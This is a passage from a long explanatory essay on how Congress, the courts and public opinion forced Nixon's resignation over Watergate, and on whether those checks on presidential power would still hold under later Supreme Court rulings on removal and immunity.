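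The timing of the last shift fits their view that Congress led. Support for removal stayed between 46% and 48% from spring until mid-July 1974, then jumped to 57% after the Supreme Court's ruling and the House Judiciary Committee's votes. The recording of 23 June 1972 is often credited with the jump but probably had little to do with it, because Nixon released the transcript on 5 August, the last day of Gallup's interviewing for its final poll on his approval.

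In April 1974 Gallup asked separately about a Senate trial and about removal, and found that a majority of Americans already favoured a trial. Support for a trial is the better measure of whether the House was ahead of the public, because removal was up to the Senate. The House Judiciary Committee therefore had public support for sending Nixon to trial before it voted, and its votes then appear to have helped convince people that he should be removed. In October 1973, too, most of the impeachment resolutions came after the public anger.

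### What publicity depended on

*Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for May 17, 2017* (Rasmussen, 2017) points out that most households in 1973 could choose between three networks and perhaps a public station. With so few channels, even people with little interest in politics saw some of the same Watergate testimony as everyone else. In the first two weeks of the hearings, New York's network stations received 1,652 complaints about their coverage, mostly because it had replaced daytime soap operas, and only 181 compliments.

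The Post's reporting also depended on sources who could talk without losing their jobs. Felt had warned Woodward that the White House wanted to go to court to identify them. Nixon's campaign subpoenaed reporters' notes in February 1973, in the Democrats' lawsuit, but Judge Charles Richey refused to enforce the subpoenas. The reporters' silence helped protect Felt, but the White House had identified him by October 1972, when Haldeman told Nixon that he was leaking. They left him alone because he knew too much about the FBI's secrets and could reveal them if Nixon fired him.

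Most reporters also relied on official proceedings, taking up Watergate in earnest only after the courts and Congress had begun to expose it. Some of what they reported on their own was wrong. Walter Cronkite of CBS, for instance, falsely implicated the White House aide Patrick Buchanan in money laundering. The size of the television audience depended on how dramatic the proceedings were. Viewers drifted away in the autumn when the Ervin committee turned to campaign dirty tricks, and the public stations voted to stop showing every session in full. After the outcry over Cox's firing, the stations missed only two days.

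## Why did Congress turn against Nixon?

In July 1973 Robert Drinan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced a resolution to impeach Nixon, prompted by Watergate and the secret bombing of Cambodia. Leaders of both parties ignored it. Tip O'Neill, the House majority leader, later said it would have lost by about 400 votes to 20. On 29 July 1974, a week before Nixon released the recording of 23 June 1972, John Rhodes, who led the House Republicans, estimated that as many as 300 members would vote to impeach. The recording destroyed Nixon's chances in the Senate, but he had almost certainly lost the House already.

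### The House inquiry

The House Judiciary Committee had 21 Democrats and 17 Republicans. On 30 October 1973, ten days after Cox's firing, it voted strictly along party lines to begin considering impeachment. Its chairman, Peter Rodino of New Jersey, then set out to make the inquiry look less partisan than that vote. In December he hired John Doar, a Republican who had worked on civil rights under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, to run it. Doar's staff grew to about 100, including 43 lawyers, and indexed the evidence on more than 500,000 cards.

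Both men thought leaks and the use of witnesses given immunity had harmed the Ervin hearings, so they worked in private. Until their own hearings began, only Rodino, the senior Republican Edward Hutchinson and the two sides' chief lawyers could see the evidence, according to GPO's *Deschler's Precedents*, an official compilation of House practice.

The full House authorised the inquiry on 6 February 1974 by 410 votes to 4. The vote settled doubts about the inquiry's legal authority, which arose because the House's rules did not assign impeachment to any committee, but it was not a test of support for impeachment. It also let Hutchinson issue subpoenas himself, though the Democratic majority could overrule him.

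Doar's staff reported that month that a president could be impeached for serious abuses of office that broke no criminal law. The White House insisted that impeachment required a serious crime, and most of the committee's Republicans agreed. The disagreement mattered in July because much of what Nixon had done with the IRS and the FBI was easier to describe as abuse than to prosecute.

### The Road Map

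Jaworski had evidence that the committee needed, but grand jury material is secret by law, so he could not simply hand it over. He had also decided not to indict Nixon, because he thought the Constitution left action against a sitting president to Congress.

The grand jurors asked Judge Sirica to send their evidence to the House. On 1 March 1974, the day the grand jury indicted seven of Nixon's former aides, prosecutors gave Sirica a briefcase containing testimony, documents and White House tapes. Lawfare notes that sending this evidence to the House required a court order.

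The evidence came with an index that became known as the Road Map. It had a two-page summary, 53 numbered statements of fact and 97 supporting documents (National Archives, 2018). It did not argue that Nixon had committed a crime or that the House should impeach him. *The Watergate Road Map* (Goldsmith and Wittes, 2018) called it "almost entirely non-argumentative". The lack of argument made it easier for a judge to approve the transfer and harder for Nixon's defenders to dismiss the contents as a prosecutor's opinion.

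Lawyers for the indicted aides objected, but on 18 March Sirica approved sending the grand jury report to the committee, and an appeals court let the transfer go ahead. Lawfare's *Jaworski's Road Map May Not Guide Mueller* points out that Nixon could also have fought it but unexpectedly chose not to, which gave Jaworski some protection against the charge of taking sides. Jaworski told an interviewer in 1977 that no court had ever allowed such a transfer before, according to Michigan Public (2018).

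The committee benefited from Cox's victory in court. The briefcase held recordings that Nixon had surrendered after firing Cox, including one from 21 March 1973 in which Nixon and Dean discussed paying Howard Hunt to keep quiet.

### The edited transcripts

Rodino and Doar still thought their case was too circumstantial. On 11 April the committee voted 33 to 3 to subpoena recordings of 42 conversations. Nixon wanted to refuse, but his lawyer, James St. Clair, and other advisers told him that refusing would be politically untenable. Nixon thought he could stall Jaworski for months, but not the committee. He therefore published edited transcripts on 30 April and kept the tapes.

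The transcripts that Nixon said would "tell it all" did him great harm, especially among Republicans. A few newspapers printed them in full, and paperback editions sold more than a million copies. In them, Nixon talked crudely with his aides about how to contain a criminal investigation. Lawrence Hogan, a Maryland Republican who had often defended Nixon in the committee, said that the untruths and "immoral attitudes" in the transcripts had begun to turn him against Nixon.

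The editing caused further trouble in July, when the committee published its own transcripts of eight conversations. The committee had used better equipment, and its transcripts included some damaging passages that Nixon's staff had removed or heard differently.

The committee issued seven more subpoenas in May and June, and Nixon rejected them all. On 30 May it voted 28 to 10 to warn him that members might assume the missing tapes were incriminating and might treat his refusal as grounds for impeachment. Eight Republicans supported the warning.

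Republicans in Congress could also see that they might lose their own seats if they stood by Nixon. Between February and June 1974, Democrats won five of six special elections for vacant House seats. Republicans had held all five of those districts, including Gerald Ford's old district in Michigan.

### The July debate

From 9 May to 21 June the committee examined the evidence behind closed doors. Members received about 650 statements of information with more than 7,200 pages of supporting material, and listened to 19 recordings. The staff drew no conclusions. Nixon's lawyer, St. Clair, attended, presented a response and questioned witnesses. According to GPO, the committee heard every witness he proposed. This is strong evidence that the committee gave Nixon a chance to defend himself.

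Doar gave up his neutrality in mid-July and argued for impeachment. Albert Jenner, the Republicans' chief lawyer, told the committee he agreed with every word, and the Republicans promptly replaced him.

The House changed its rules on 22 July to let television carry the committee's debate. By then seven members from the political middle were drafting articles of impeachment together. Four were Republicans: Tom Railsback, Hamilton Fish, William Cohen and Caldwell Butler. The other three, Walter Flowers, James Mann and Ray Thornton, were southern Democrats, and Flowers came from Alabama, which had voted for Nixon in 1972. The draft gave other hesitant members a text that liberal Democrats had not written.

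Nixon's defenders attacked the draft for lacking "specificity", meaning dates, names and particular acts. Charles Sandman of New Jersey said he would vote to impeach if anyone gave him direct evidence. Charles Wiggins of California said that a supposition, however persuasive, was not evidence. The tactic worried the other side until Doar handed out summaries of the evidence and one Democrat after another read Nixon's acts into the record. The complaint about the wording was fair, and the committee could meet it by putting the details in its report, but the demand for direct evidence was harder to answer without the tapes Nixon was withholding.

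### The articles and the votes

The committee voted on five articles and adopted three.

| Article | Charge | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, 27 July | Obstructing the Watergate investigation | 21–0 | 6–11 | 27–11 |
| II, 29 July | Abusing presidential power | 21–0 | 7–10 | 28–10 |
| III, 30 July | Defying the committee's subpoenas | 19–2 | 2–15 | 21–17 |
| Rejected, 30 July | Concealing the bombing of Cambodia | 12–9 | 0–17 | 12–26 |
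| Rejected, 30 July | Tax fraud and unlawful benefits | 12–9 | 0–17 | 12–26 |

The official totals fit only six Republican votes for the first article of impeachment and seven for the second, though some accounts differ. The Nevada Appeal reported seven and eight, and watergate.info lists Railsback as opposing Article II.

Article I accused Nixon of directing a plan to delay the investigation of the break-in and protect those responsible. It listed nine methods, including false statements, hush money, misuse of the CIA and passing information from the Justice Department to suspects. Nixon had given suspects such information when he repeated what Henry Petersen told him.

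Article II covered conduct going back to 1969. It accused Nixon of trying to use the tax service against opponents, ordering wiretaps for purposes unrelated to national security, and keeping a secret investigative unit, the Plumbers. It also charged him with failing to act when he knew his subordinates were obstructing inquiries, and with interfering with the FBI, the CIA and the special prosecutor. Wiggins warned that Congress would be claiming a right to impeach presidents who had broken no law. Robert McClory of Illinois, the committee's second-ranking Republican, had voted against Article I but thought Article II dealt with the central issue, a president's duty to see that the laws are carried out.

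Nobody seriously disputed that Nixon had concealed the bombing of Cambodia. But a few leaders of Congress had known about it and done nothing, and many members thought he had acted within his powers as commander in chief. John Conyers, who proposed the article of impeachment over the bombing, later said that adopting it would have meant condemning earlier presidents and admitting that Congress had failed in its duties.

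The tax article also had a factual basis, since a congressional committee had found in April that Nixon owed $476,431 in unpaid tax and interest. Opponents answered that the evidence did not prove Nixon intended to commit fraud and that cheating on taxes was not an abuse of presidential power. The article also covered money the government had spent on Nixon's private homes at the Secret Service's request.

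### Why the subpoena article nearly failed

Article III charged Nixon with defying eight subpoenas, which covered 147 tapes by the Nevada Appeal's count. McClory introduced it, but Hogan was the only other Republican to vote for it. Flowers and Mann, two of the southern Democrats who had helped draft the first two articles, voted against it.

Opponents said the committee should have asked a court to enforce its subpoenas or asked the House to hold Nixon in contempt. Many members could reasonably prefer going to court, because the Supreme Court had ruled on Jaworski's subpoena only six days earlier and Nixon had promised to obey. Railsback also feared that adding more articles would look like "political overkill".

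McClory replied that executive privilege had no place in an impeachment inquiry. His case was strong because the Constitution gives the House the sole power to impeach, and a president who decides which evidence it may see can largely control the result. Going to court would have let judges set the limits of the inquiry, and the Ervin committee's suit had already failed. Yet only two of the committee's 17 Republicans thought defying it was impeachable. The House had no practical way to get the tapes itself, and the recording that finally turned its remaining Republicans against Nixon came out because a court enforced a prosecutor's subpoena.

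### The tape of 23 June 1972

Nixon began delivering the tapes on 30 July. St. Clair had defended him for seven months without hearing any of them, because Nixon had never given him access. On 2 August, St. Clair and Alexander Haig showed Wiggins the transcript for 23 June 1972. Wiggins concluded that Nixon had no hope in the House and probably none in the Senate.

Nixon released the transcript on 5 August. It showed that six days after the arrests, he had approved the plan to use the CIA against the FBI. Nixon had told the public, Congress and his own lawyer that he learned of the cover-up only in March 1973. He admitted that he had misled them, and blamed a lapse of memory.

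All ten Republicans who had voted against every article in committee now said or indicated that they would support Article I. Sandman had the specific evidence he had asked for and called it "devastating". Wiggins urged Nixon to resign, though he still opposed the other two articles. Rhodes announced that he would vote to impeach. Earl Landgrebe, an Indiana Republican, was one of the few who held out, saying, "Don't confuse me with the facts."

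The transcript was so damaging partly because Nixon's defenders had relied so heavily on the lack of direct proof. They could also now say that he had lied to them, which gave them a respectable way to change sides. Some may have welcomed that, with elections three months away.

### What Nixon heard about the Senate

Convicting Nixon would have taken 67 of the Senate's 100 votes, so he needed 34 to survive. There were 57 Democrats, and Harry Byrd of Virginia, an independent, usually sat with them. The other 42 senators were 41 Republicans and James Buckley of New York, a member of the Conservative Party who sat with the Republicans. Even if every Democrat and Byrd had voted to convict, at least nine of those 42 would have had to join them. Each southern Democrat who stayed loyal to Nixon would have raised that number by one.

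On 29 July Hugh Scott, the Senate Republican leader, counted about 60 votes for conviction, seven fewer than needed, so Nixon could still hope for an acquittal. The day after the transcript appeared, Senator Bob Dole guessed that Nixon, who might have had 40 votes for acquittal a week earlier, now had no more than 20.

Barry Goldwater of Arizona, Scott and Rhodes went to see Nixon late on 7 August. Goldwater was the best-known conservative in the party, so Nixon could not dismiss him as a liberal critic. Rhodes told Nixon the House would certainly impeach him. Goldwater and Scott said at most about 15 senators would vote to acquit. On that count, at least 27 of the 42 Republican senators would have voted to remove him. Scott told reporters afterwards that they had not pressed Nixon to resign, only told him the situation was "very gloomy".

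Nixon made his final decision that night, told the country on 8 August and left office the next day. In his speech he said he was resigning because he had lost support in Congress, and he did not admit to any crime. Under Article II of the Constitution, he could have stayed in office and fought the charges. The House debate was due to begin on 19 August, and a Senate trial was unlikely to start before November and could have run into January. His resignation under the threat of conviction spared the country that trial, but it also meant that the House never voted on the articles of impeachment. On 20 August the House accepted the committee's report 412 to 3, without debate.

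### Did the system work, or was it lucky?

Many Americans concluded that "the system worked", and Stanley Kutler was similarly confident in the courts and Congress. Much evidence supports this view, because one institution often made up for another's failure. When Wright Patman's committee refused him subpoenas, the Senate opened its own inquiry. Cox's staff kept working after Nixon fired him, and Jaworski took his place.

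Others think the checks on Nixon came much closer to failing, partly because David Greenberg doubts whether investigators would have persisted without the press. The institutions were also less independent of one another than they appear. Cox's lawsuit, the protests at his firing, the Supreme Court case and the committee's best evidence all concerned the same recordings, so a single change in 1971 or 1973 might have weakened them all.

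A third group thinks the argument is framed wrongly. Noam Chomsky, the linguist and political critic, wrote in 1973 that Nixon's real mistake was using against powerful people methods the government had long used against radicals. The committee's refusal to impeach him over Cambodia gives this some support.

Considering each turning point separately helps show how much depended on luck. The existence of the tapes and Democratic control of Congress seem closest to indispensable.

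Without a recording system, Nixon would probably have finished his term. Dean would still have accused him, and prosecutors would still have convicted some of his aides. But Nixon and Haldeman would have contradicted Dean, and Congress would have had to take the word of a confessed conspirator over a president's. Article II would have held up better, because Johnnie Walters had kept the enemies list and described under oath what Dean had asked of him. But even with the tapes, ten of the 17 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee rejected that article, so the nine Republican senators needed to convict would have been very hard to find without them.

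Burning the tapes in July 1973 would have been more dangerous for Nixon than never having made them. The public already knew about them, and members of Congress could have drawn the same adverse inference that the committee later threatened to draw from his refusals. But that inference would have been weaker evidence than a recording of his own voice. That summer O'Neill could count only about 20 votes for impeachment, and no court had yet ordered Nixon to produce anything. Nixon would have faced a few months of outrage and probably survived, unless an aide had testified convincingly about who gave the order.

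A Republican Congress would have helped Nixon most at the beginning. If the House Judiciary Committee's party numbers had been reversed and each party had divided in the same proportions, Article I would still have passed by about 24 votes to 14, while Article III would have failed. This rough calculation assumes that the inquiry reached a vote, but Republican chairmen could have declined to issue subpoenas or schedule hearings. A Republican Senate would also have had less reason to insist on an independent prosecutor before confirming Richardson. Some Republicans would still have pressed for the truth, as they did when the Senate voted unanimously to create the Ervin committee and when Republican leaders demanded a new prosecutor after Cox's firing. But they would have found it harder to force their own party's leaders to act.

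Spiro Agnew's resignation was lucky for those who wanted Nixon out. Prosecutors in Maryland had been investigating Agnew for taking bribes, a case unrelated to Watergate, and he left office ten days before Cox was fired. If he had remained vice president, many Democrats would have hesitated to make him president. They could have tried to remove both men, but Speaker Carl Albert, a Democrat, was next in line, and Republicans would have called it a coup. Albert was in fact next in line for the eight weeks between Agnew's resignation and Gerald Ford's confirmation as vice president. Some liberal Democrats urged him to hold up the confirmation and take the presidency himself, but he refused. Both houses confirmed Ford by huge majorities, so by 1974 Republicans could remove Nixon and keep the White House. If Agnew had stayed, the June tape might still have forced Nixon out, but probably later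 and after a much uglier fight.

Defying the Supreme Court would probably not have saved Nixon. The best argument that it might have is that the transcript of 23 June would have stayed secret. But the main objection to Article III was that the committee had not gone to court, and defying a court order would have removed that objection. Before the transcript came out, Scott's count was only seven votes short of conviction, and Nixon's refusal to obey a unanimous Court could well have supplied them. Nobody can be sure, because the senators never had to decide.

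### The case that Nixon was wronged

A minority of writers think the courts and prosecutors treated Nixon unfairly. The most persistent is Geoff Shepard, a lawyer on Nixon's defence team, who in 2018 asked the court to unseal the Road Map. In his books he argues that prosecutors met Sirica privately to discuss the cases and that the Road Map misled the committee about Nixon's part in the last payment to Hunt. He also says Nixon brought in the CIA in June 1972 to hide the names of campaign donors, not to protect the people behind the burglary.

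The complaint about private meetings is the most serious, because a judge should not discuss a pending case with only one side. But it mainly concerns the trials of Nixon's aides, and the committee reached its own judgement after hearing tapes and witnesses with Nixon's lawyer present. Nixon also had a fair grievance about the grand jury, which named him as a conspirator without giving him a trial where he could respond.

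The argument that Nixon wanted only to hide donors' names is a weaker defense, because he still approved a false story about national security to stop an FBI investigation. Even Wiggins, who had defended Nixon to the end of the committee's debate, thought the transcript was enough to support a charge of conspiracy to obstruct justice.

### The pardon

On 8 September 1974 President Ford pardoned Nixon for every federal offence he had committed or might have committed as president. Prosecutors had not charged him with anything. Ford argued in his proclamation that a fair trial could not begin for a year or more, that the prospect of one would divide the country in the meantime, and that giving up his office was already an unprecedented penalty for Nixon.

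In a Gallup poll taken that week, 53% of Americans said Ford should not pardon Nixon and 38% said he should. Some suspected that the two men had made a deal. Ford told a House subcommittee in October that Haig had raised the possibility of a pardon with him on 1 August, before Nixon resigned, but that there had been no deal. No evidence has since proved him wrong, but the suspicion lasted because of that conversation with Haig.

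Three Democrats on the Judiciary Committee wanted to pursue the unanswered subpoenas and complete the record. Rodino refused and said that "impeachment is dead". Nixon conceded only that he had been wrong not to act "more decisively and more forthrightly" over Watergate.

The checks had forced Nixon from office, but no jury decided whether he had committed a crime. On 1 January 1975 a jury convicted Mitchell, Haldeman and Ehrlichman of conspiracy, obstruction of justice and perjury, and all three went to prison for a cover-up that Nixon had approved.

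## Would the same checks hold today, AI aside?

Only a regulation had protected Cox. After Nixon resigned, Congress passed a statute giving future prosecutors similar protection, but it lapsed in 1999. Since then, the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to fire officials and given former presidents broad immunity from prosecution, and the Senate has twice acquitted a president whose party mostly stood by him. AI caused none of these changes. Some checks have lasted better. *United States v. Nixon* is still good law, and in November 2026 voters gave the president's opponents control of both houses of Congress.

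### The independent counsel

The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 created a prosecutor called the independent counsel. The act was a response to the misdeeds of Nixon's administration, according to Reason (2026). When the attorney general received credible allegations against a president or senior official and requested a counsel, three federal judges chose one. Chief Justice Burger and his successors picked the judges, according to SCOTUSblog.

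Only the attorney general could dismiss an independent counsel, and at first only for disability or "extraordinary impropriety", a phrase close to the one in Cox's charter. Congress loosened this to "good cause" in 1982. The U.S. Code's later text, *Removal of an independent counsel; termination of office*, also required the attorney general to report a dismissal promptly to the judges and Congress. A dismissed counsel could sue to get the job back. Rules like these, which allow an official's removal only for stated reasons, are called for-cause protection.

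Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, challenged the law when independent counsel Alexia Morrison investigated his role in a dispute over documents withheld from Congress. He lost 7–1 at the Supreme Court in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Chief Justice Rehnquist, who had recused himself from the tapes case, wrote the opinion. He concluded that the law did not stop the president from doing his constitutional job, since the attorney general could still fire a counsel who misbehaved.

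### Scalia's dissent and the case for presidential control

Point of Order's *A Government of Men* (2025) recounts that Antonin Scalia began his lone dissent with the boast that Americans have "a government of laws and not of men". Cox had used the same words the night Nixon had him fired. Scalia used them to argue that Congress could not put a prosecutor beyond the president's control.

Scalia argued that Article II gives the president all of the executive power, not just some of it, a point the Washington Examiner's *Scalia's Finest Opinion* stresses. Because prosecuting crimes is an executive power, he concluded that the statute was unconstitutional in taking control of some prosecutions away from the president. This reasoning is the core of unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, including the power to remove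 its officials.

Scalia also objected on practical grounds that an independent counsel has one target and every reason to find something, while an ordinary prosecutor has many cases and limited money, so he has to drop the weak ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Justice Scalia's Strong Words on the Independent Counsel Act* quotes his warning, borrowed from Justice Robert Jackson, about "picking the man and then searching the law books". If an ordinary prosecutor abuses his power, voters can blame the president who kept him in the job, but they did not elect the judges who chose the independent counsel. Scalia thought the proper remedies for a president who abused his control of prosecutions were impeachment and elections.

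Defenders of presidential control still rely mainly on this point about accountability. National Review's *On Independence Day, let’s reclaim independence from the ‘fourth branch’* argues that any limit on firing officials weakens voters' control over them. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, adds that the power to fire officials belongs to "any president", so presidents of both parties can use it.

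Watergate itself gives them a good argument. No statute protected Cox or Jaworski, and Nixon still fell.

Experience with the independent counsel statute won many people who had no sympathy for Nixon over to Justice Scalia's view of it. Lawrence Walsh spent more than six years investigating the Iran-Contra affair, which infuriated Republicans. Kenneth Starr began by investigating an Arkansas land deal and ended up investigating President Clinton's affair with a White House intern, which led the House to impeach Clinton in 1998. Clinton's attorney general, Janet Reno, opposed renewing the law and told Congress that she was paraphrasing Scalia, according to Lawfare's *Morrison v. Olson Is Bad Law*. Elena Kagan, now one of the Court's liberals, has called his dissent one of the greatest ever. Congress let the law expire in June 1999.

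Scalia was more convincing about prosecutors with a single target than about accountability. If the president controls prosecutors, he supervises any investigation of himself. Voters can punish him for abusing that control only if they find out in time, and a second-term president will not face them again. Nixon suffered politically in October 1973 partly because his opponents controlled Congress.

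### Today's special counsel

The Justice Department replaced the statute with a regulation in July 1999, so today's special counsel is protected in much the same way as Cox was. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the attorney general personally may remove a special counsel, for misconduct, conflict of interest or "other good cause", and must give the reason in writing. Breaking departmental policy counts as good cause, a much easier standard to meet than the "extraordinary improprieties" in Cox's charter.

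Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the attorney general also decides what the special counsel may investigate and can block a step that departs too far from the department's normal practice. Congress learns of any such veto when the investigation ends. The regulations don't require the consent of congressional leaders to dismiss a special counsel, which Nixon would have needed to dismiss Jaworski. The last section of *28 C.F.R. Part 600* (1999), headed "No creation of rights", would make it harder for a dismissed counsel to sue.

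The regulation also omits the express power to contest executive privilege that helped Jaworski win the tapes case. A special counsel today has the general powers of a federal prosecutor and would have to argue that these include the power to contest privilege.

Even the department's authority to appoint such prosecutors is now in doubt. In July 2024 Aileen Cannon, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed the case against Donald Trump over classified documents he had kept after his first term, ruling that no statute authorised the appointment of the special counsel, Jack Smith. The Supreme Court had said in *United States v. Nixon* that the attorney general had this authority, but she treated the passage as a side remark that did not bind her. An appeals court in Washington had taken the opposite view in 2019. The Justice Department dropped its appeal after Trump won the 2024 election, so no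 higher court reviewed her ruling.

Smith also gave up his other case against Trump, over the attempt to overturn the 2020 election, because the department has held since 1973 that it cannot prosecute a sitting president. In August 2025 Point of Order discussed the news that the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency with a similar name, was investigating Smith.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused them of none of these and said keeping them would not fit his administration's priorities.

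Until then the leading precedents had differed on the president's power to remove officials. *Myers v. United States* (1926) let presidents remove executive officials freely, but *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission, on the theory that its work was partly legislative and partly judicial. From 2010 the Supreme Court kept narrowing that exception. It let Slaughter's dismissal take effect while her case was pending, and on 29 June 2026 it ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

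Chief Justice Roberts wrote that anyone exercising executive power exercises the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them at will. He added that if anything was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, "we overrule it". He thought independence from the president mostly makes agencies more dependent on Congress, and that dividing control makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame.

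Justice Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, answered that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built the government around the 1935 ruling. Kagan's vote shows that a person can admire Scalia's attack on the independent counsel without accepting his whole theory. The majority's strongest reply was that the Federal Trade Commission now writes binding rules and sues companies for billions of dollars, which is hard to call anything but executive work. But Sotomayor was more persuasive about where the principle ends.

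The ruling did not decide whether Congress can still protect prosecutors from being fired. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the justices did not expressly address "inferior officers", who work under someone who reports to the president. A special counsel is probably an inferior officer. The justices did not overrule *Morrison*, which allowed Congress to protect such an officer, but Roberts quoted Scalia's dissent in that case to support his reasoning. Trump's lawyers had admitted at the hearing that the logic of their argument also applied to inferior officers.

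The Congressional Research Service's *Special Counsel Investigations* (2019) warned that bills to protect special counsels might depend on how much force *Morrison* still had, and it has less now. If Congress revived the 1978 law, the present Court would probably strike it down, though it has not ruled that way.

The decision may matter even more for how a president fires a prosecutor. The Congressional Research Service lists as an open question whether a president may now directly remove an inferior officer whom a department head appointed. If he may, a president in Nixon's position could sign the letter himself instead of relying on someone like Richardson or Bork, and the public would lose the warning that the refusals gave in 1973. Judge Gesell's ruling that a department must follow its own regulations would be the main legal obstacle, but a president could first order the attorney general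 to revoke the regulation.

Lower-ranking officials have also lost protection or may soon lose it. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted in a separate opinion that the administration had moved to take job protection from "tens of thousands" of additional positions. A civil servant fired for refusing an order would normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Sotomayor listed this board among the agencies whose members the president can now probably fire at will, though Roberts left open an exception for bodies that work like courts. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, found it notable that the majority did not mention an exception for the civil service.

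The justices did protect the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. In a second case that day, they ruled for Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from being fired without cause. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that Trump had not given Cook a chance to answer the charges against her.

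### Could prosecutors have charged Nixon?

Ford pardoned Nixon on the common assumption that a former president could go to prison for what he had done in office. In July 2024, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. United States* that he often cannot. A former president has absolute immunity for using powers that the Constitution gives only to the president, such as the power to pardon. For his other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge would not intrude on the work of the presidency. He has no immunity for unofficial acts, but courts may not consider his motives when deciding which acts were official.

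Under these rules, Nixon could not have been convicted for firing Cox. Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, held that decisions about whom to investigate and prosecute belong entirely to the executive branch. He extended absolute immunity to Trump's discussions with Justice Department officials, including a threat to replace the acting attorney general. Nixon's wish to protect himself would have been irrelevant in court. The immunity protects only against prosecution, so Gesell could still have declared the firing illegal, and the House could still have impeached Nixon for it.

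Nixon would probably also be immune from prosecution for using the CIA to hold back the FBI, even though the recording of that plan ended his presidency. A president is in charge of both agencies, and telling the FBI to limit an investigation is close to the decisions that Roberts placed beyond prosecution. Prosecutors would want to argue that Nixon invented a security concern to protect his campaign, but that argument depends on his motive, which Roberts's opinion bars courts from considering when they decide whether an act was official.

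The payments to the burglars would be the best basis for charging Nixon. The money came from campaign funds and donors, private people delivered some of it, and no presidential power includes buying a defendant's silence. Nixon's lawyers would reply that he discussed the payments with Dean, the White House counsel, and that Hunt was threatening to reveal secret government work. A judge would have to separate the official parts of those conversations from the rest, and Nixon could appeal before any trial. He would probably be immune for any suggestion of clemency for Hunt because it involved the pardon power.

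Prosecutors would also have trouble proving the charge. The majority held that prosecutors may not use a president's immune official acts as evidence, even when they charge him with unofficial conduct. Justice Barrett, who joined most of the opinion, disagreed with this part. A jury could hear the 21 March 1973 recording about paying Hunt only if the judge found the conversation unofficial.

After the Supreme Court's 2024 immunity ruling, John Dean said that Nixon would have had a pass. He is right about most of the abuses in Article II of the impeachment but slightly overstates the case on the hush money. The ruling would also have changed less in 1974 than his remark implies, because Jaworski had already decided not to charge Nixon, and the aides he did charge would not have had immunity. The House and Senate can still impeach and convict a president for official acts. The larger effect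 is on a future president, who has less reason to fear prosecution after he leaves office. That might make him bolder in office, though it might also make it easier for him to resign.

### McGahn and Mueller

Officials have continued to refuse orders since Watergate, with mixed results. In May 2017 the Justice Department appointed Robert Mueller, a former FBI director, as special counsel to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election and any links with Trump's campaign. A month later, according to Mueller's report, Trump telephoned Donald McGahn, the White House counsel, and told him to have Mueller removed. McGahn decided he would rather resign than set off what he saw as another Saturday Night Massacre. He did not pass on the order, and Trump did not find someone else to do it.

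When newspapers reported the episode in January 2018, Trump pressed McGahn to deny it and to write a false account for the files. McGahn refused again. Mueller finished his investigation in March 2019 and wrote in his report that Trump's attempts to influence it had mostly failed because the people around him would not carry them out.

This refusal was more effective than Richardson's because the prosecutor kept his job, but it depended on what one lawyer was willing to do in private. Rod Rosenstein, the official supervising Mueller, had told senators days earlier that he would not fire Mueller without good cause, so McGahn knew Rosenstein would resist the order. The memory of 1973 seems to have deterred at least McGahn.

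### The Adams resignations

In February 2025 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors in New York to drop a corruption case against Mayor Eric Adams. Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, said the case was making it harder for Adams to help with immigration enforcement and had come too close to an election. He said he had not assessed the evidence. Trump denied asking for the dismissal.

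Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the New York office and a former clerk to Scalia, refused. She wrote to the attorney general that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered the mayor's help in exchange for ending the case, which the lawyers denied. She resigned on 13 February. Bove moved the case to the department's anti-corruption unit in Washington, where more officials quit. At least seven prosecutors had resigned before a veteran of the unit agreed to sign the request to dismiss the case. He reportedly did so to save his colleagues from being fired, a reason similar to the one Bork gave for firing Cox.

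The request went to Judge Dale Ho because federal prosecutors need a court's permission to drop charges. Ho appointed an outside lawyer to present arguments on the request. In April he dismissed the case because a judge cannot make the department prosecute anyone. He made the dismissal permanent, although the department had wanted to keep the right to bring the charges back. He wrote that everything about the request "smacks of a bargain", and he would not let the government hold the threat of prosecution over the mayor.

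More people gave up their jobs on grounds of conscience than in 1973, and several published their reasons, but they achieved less. The case ended for good, and nobody appointed a replacement for Sassoon who could revive it. The Republican majorities in Congress did not investigate, and in July the Senate confirmed Bove as an appeals court judge by 50 votes to 49.

The suspect was a mayor, not the president, so the public had less reason to be alarmed. Sassoon also had no charter, and no senator had made a vote conditional on her independence. The comparison suggests that resignations work mainly by alerting others and accomplish little when those others do not act.

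### The inspectors general

Congress passed another law in 1978 that placed inspectors general inside federal agencies to look for waste and abuse. A president may remove them, but since 2022 he must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired about 17 of them by email, effective immediately.

Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she would not reinstate them because he could give the required notice and fire them again 30 days later. Cox's case had ended in much the same way, but by then a new prosecutor was already at work. No comparable public campaign supported the inspectors general, and the president chooses their successors.

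### Do presidents still obey the courts?

The ruling that Nixon obeyed has kept its authority. Roberts cited *United States v. Nixon* in *Slaughter* as proof that a president "is not all powerful". When the Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, Trump attacked the justices, but he worked around the decision rather than defying it, by imposing new tariffs under a different law.

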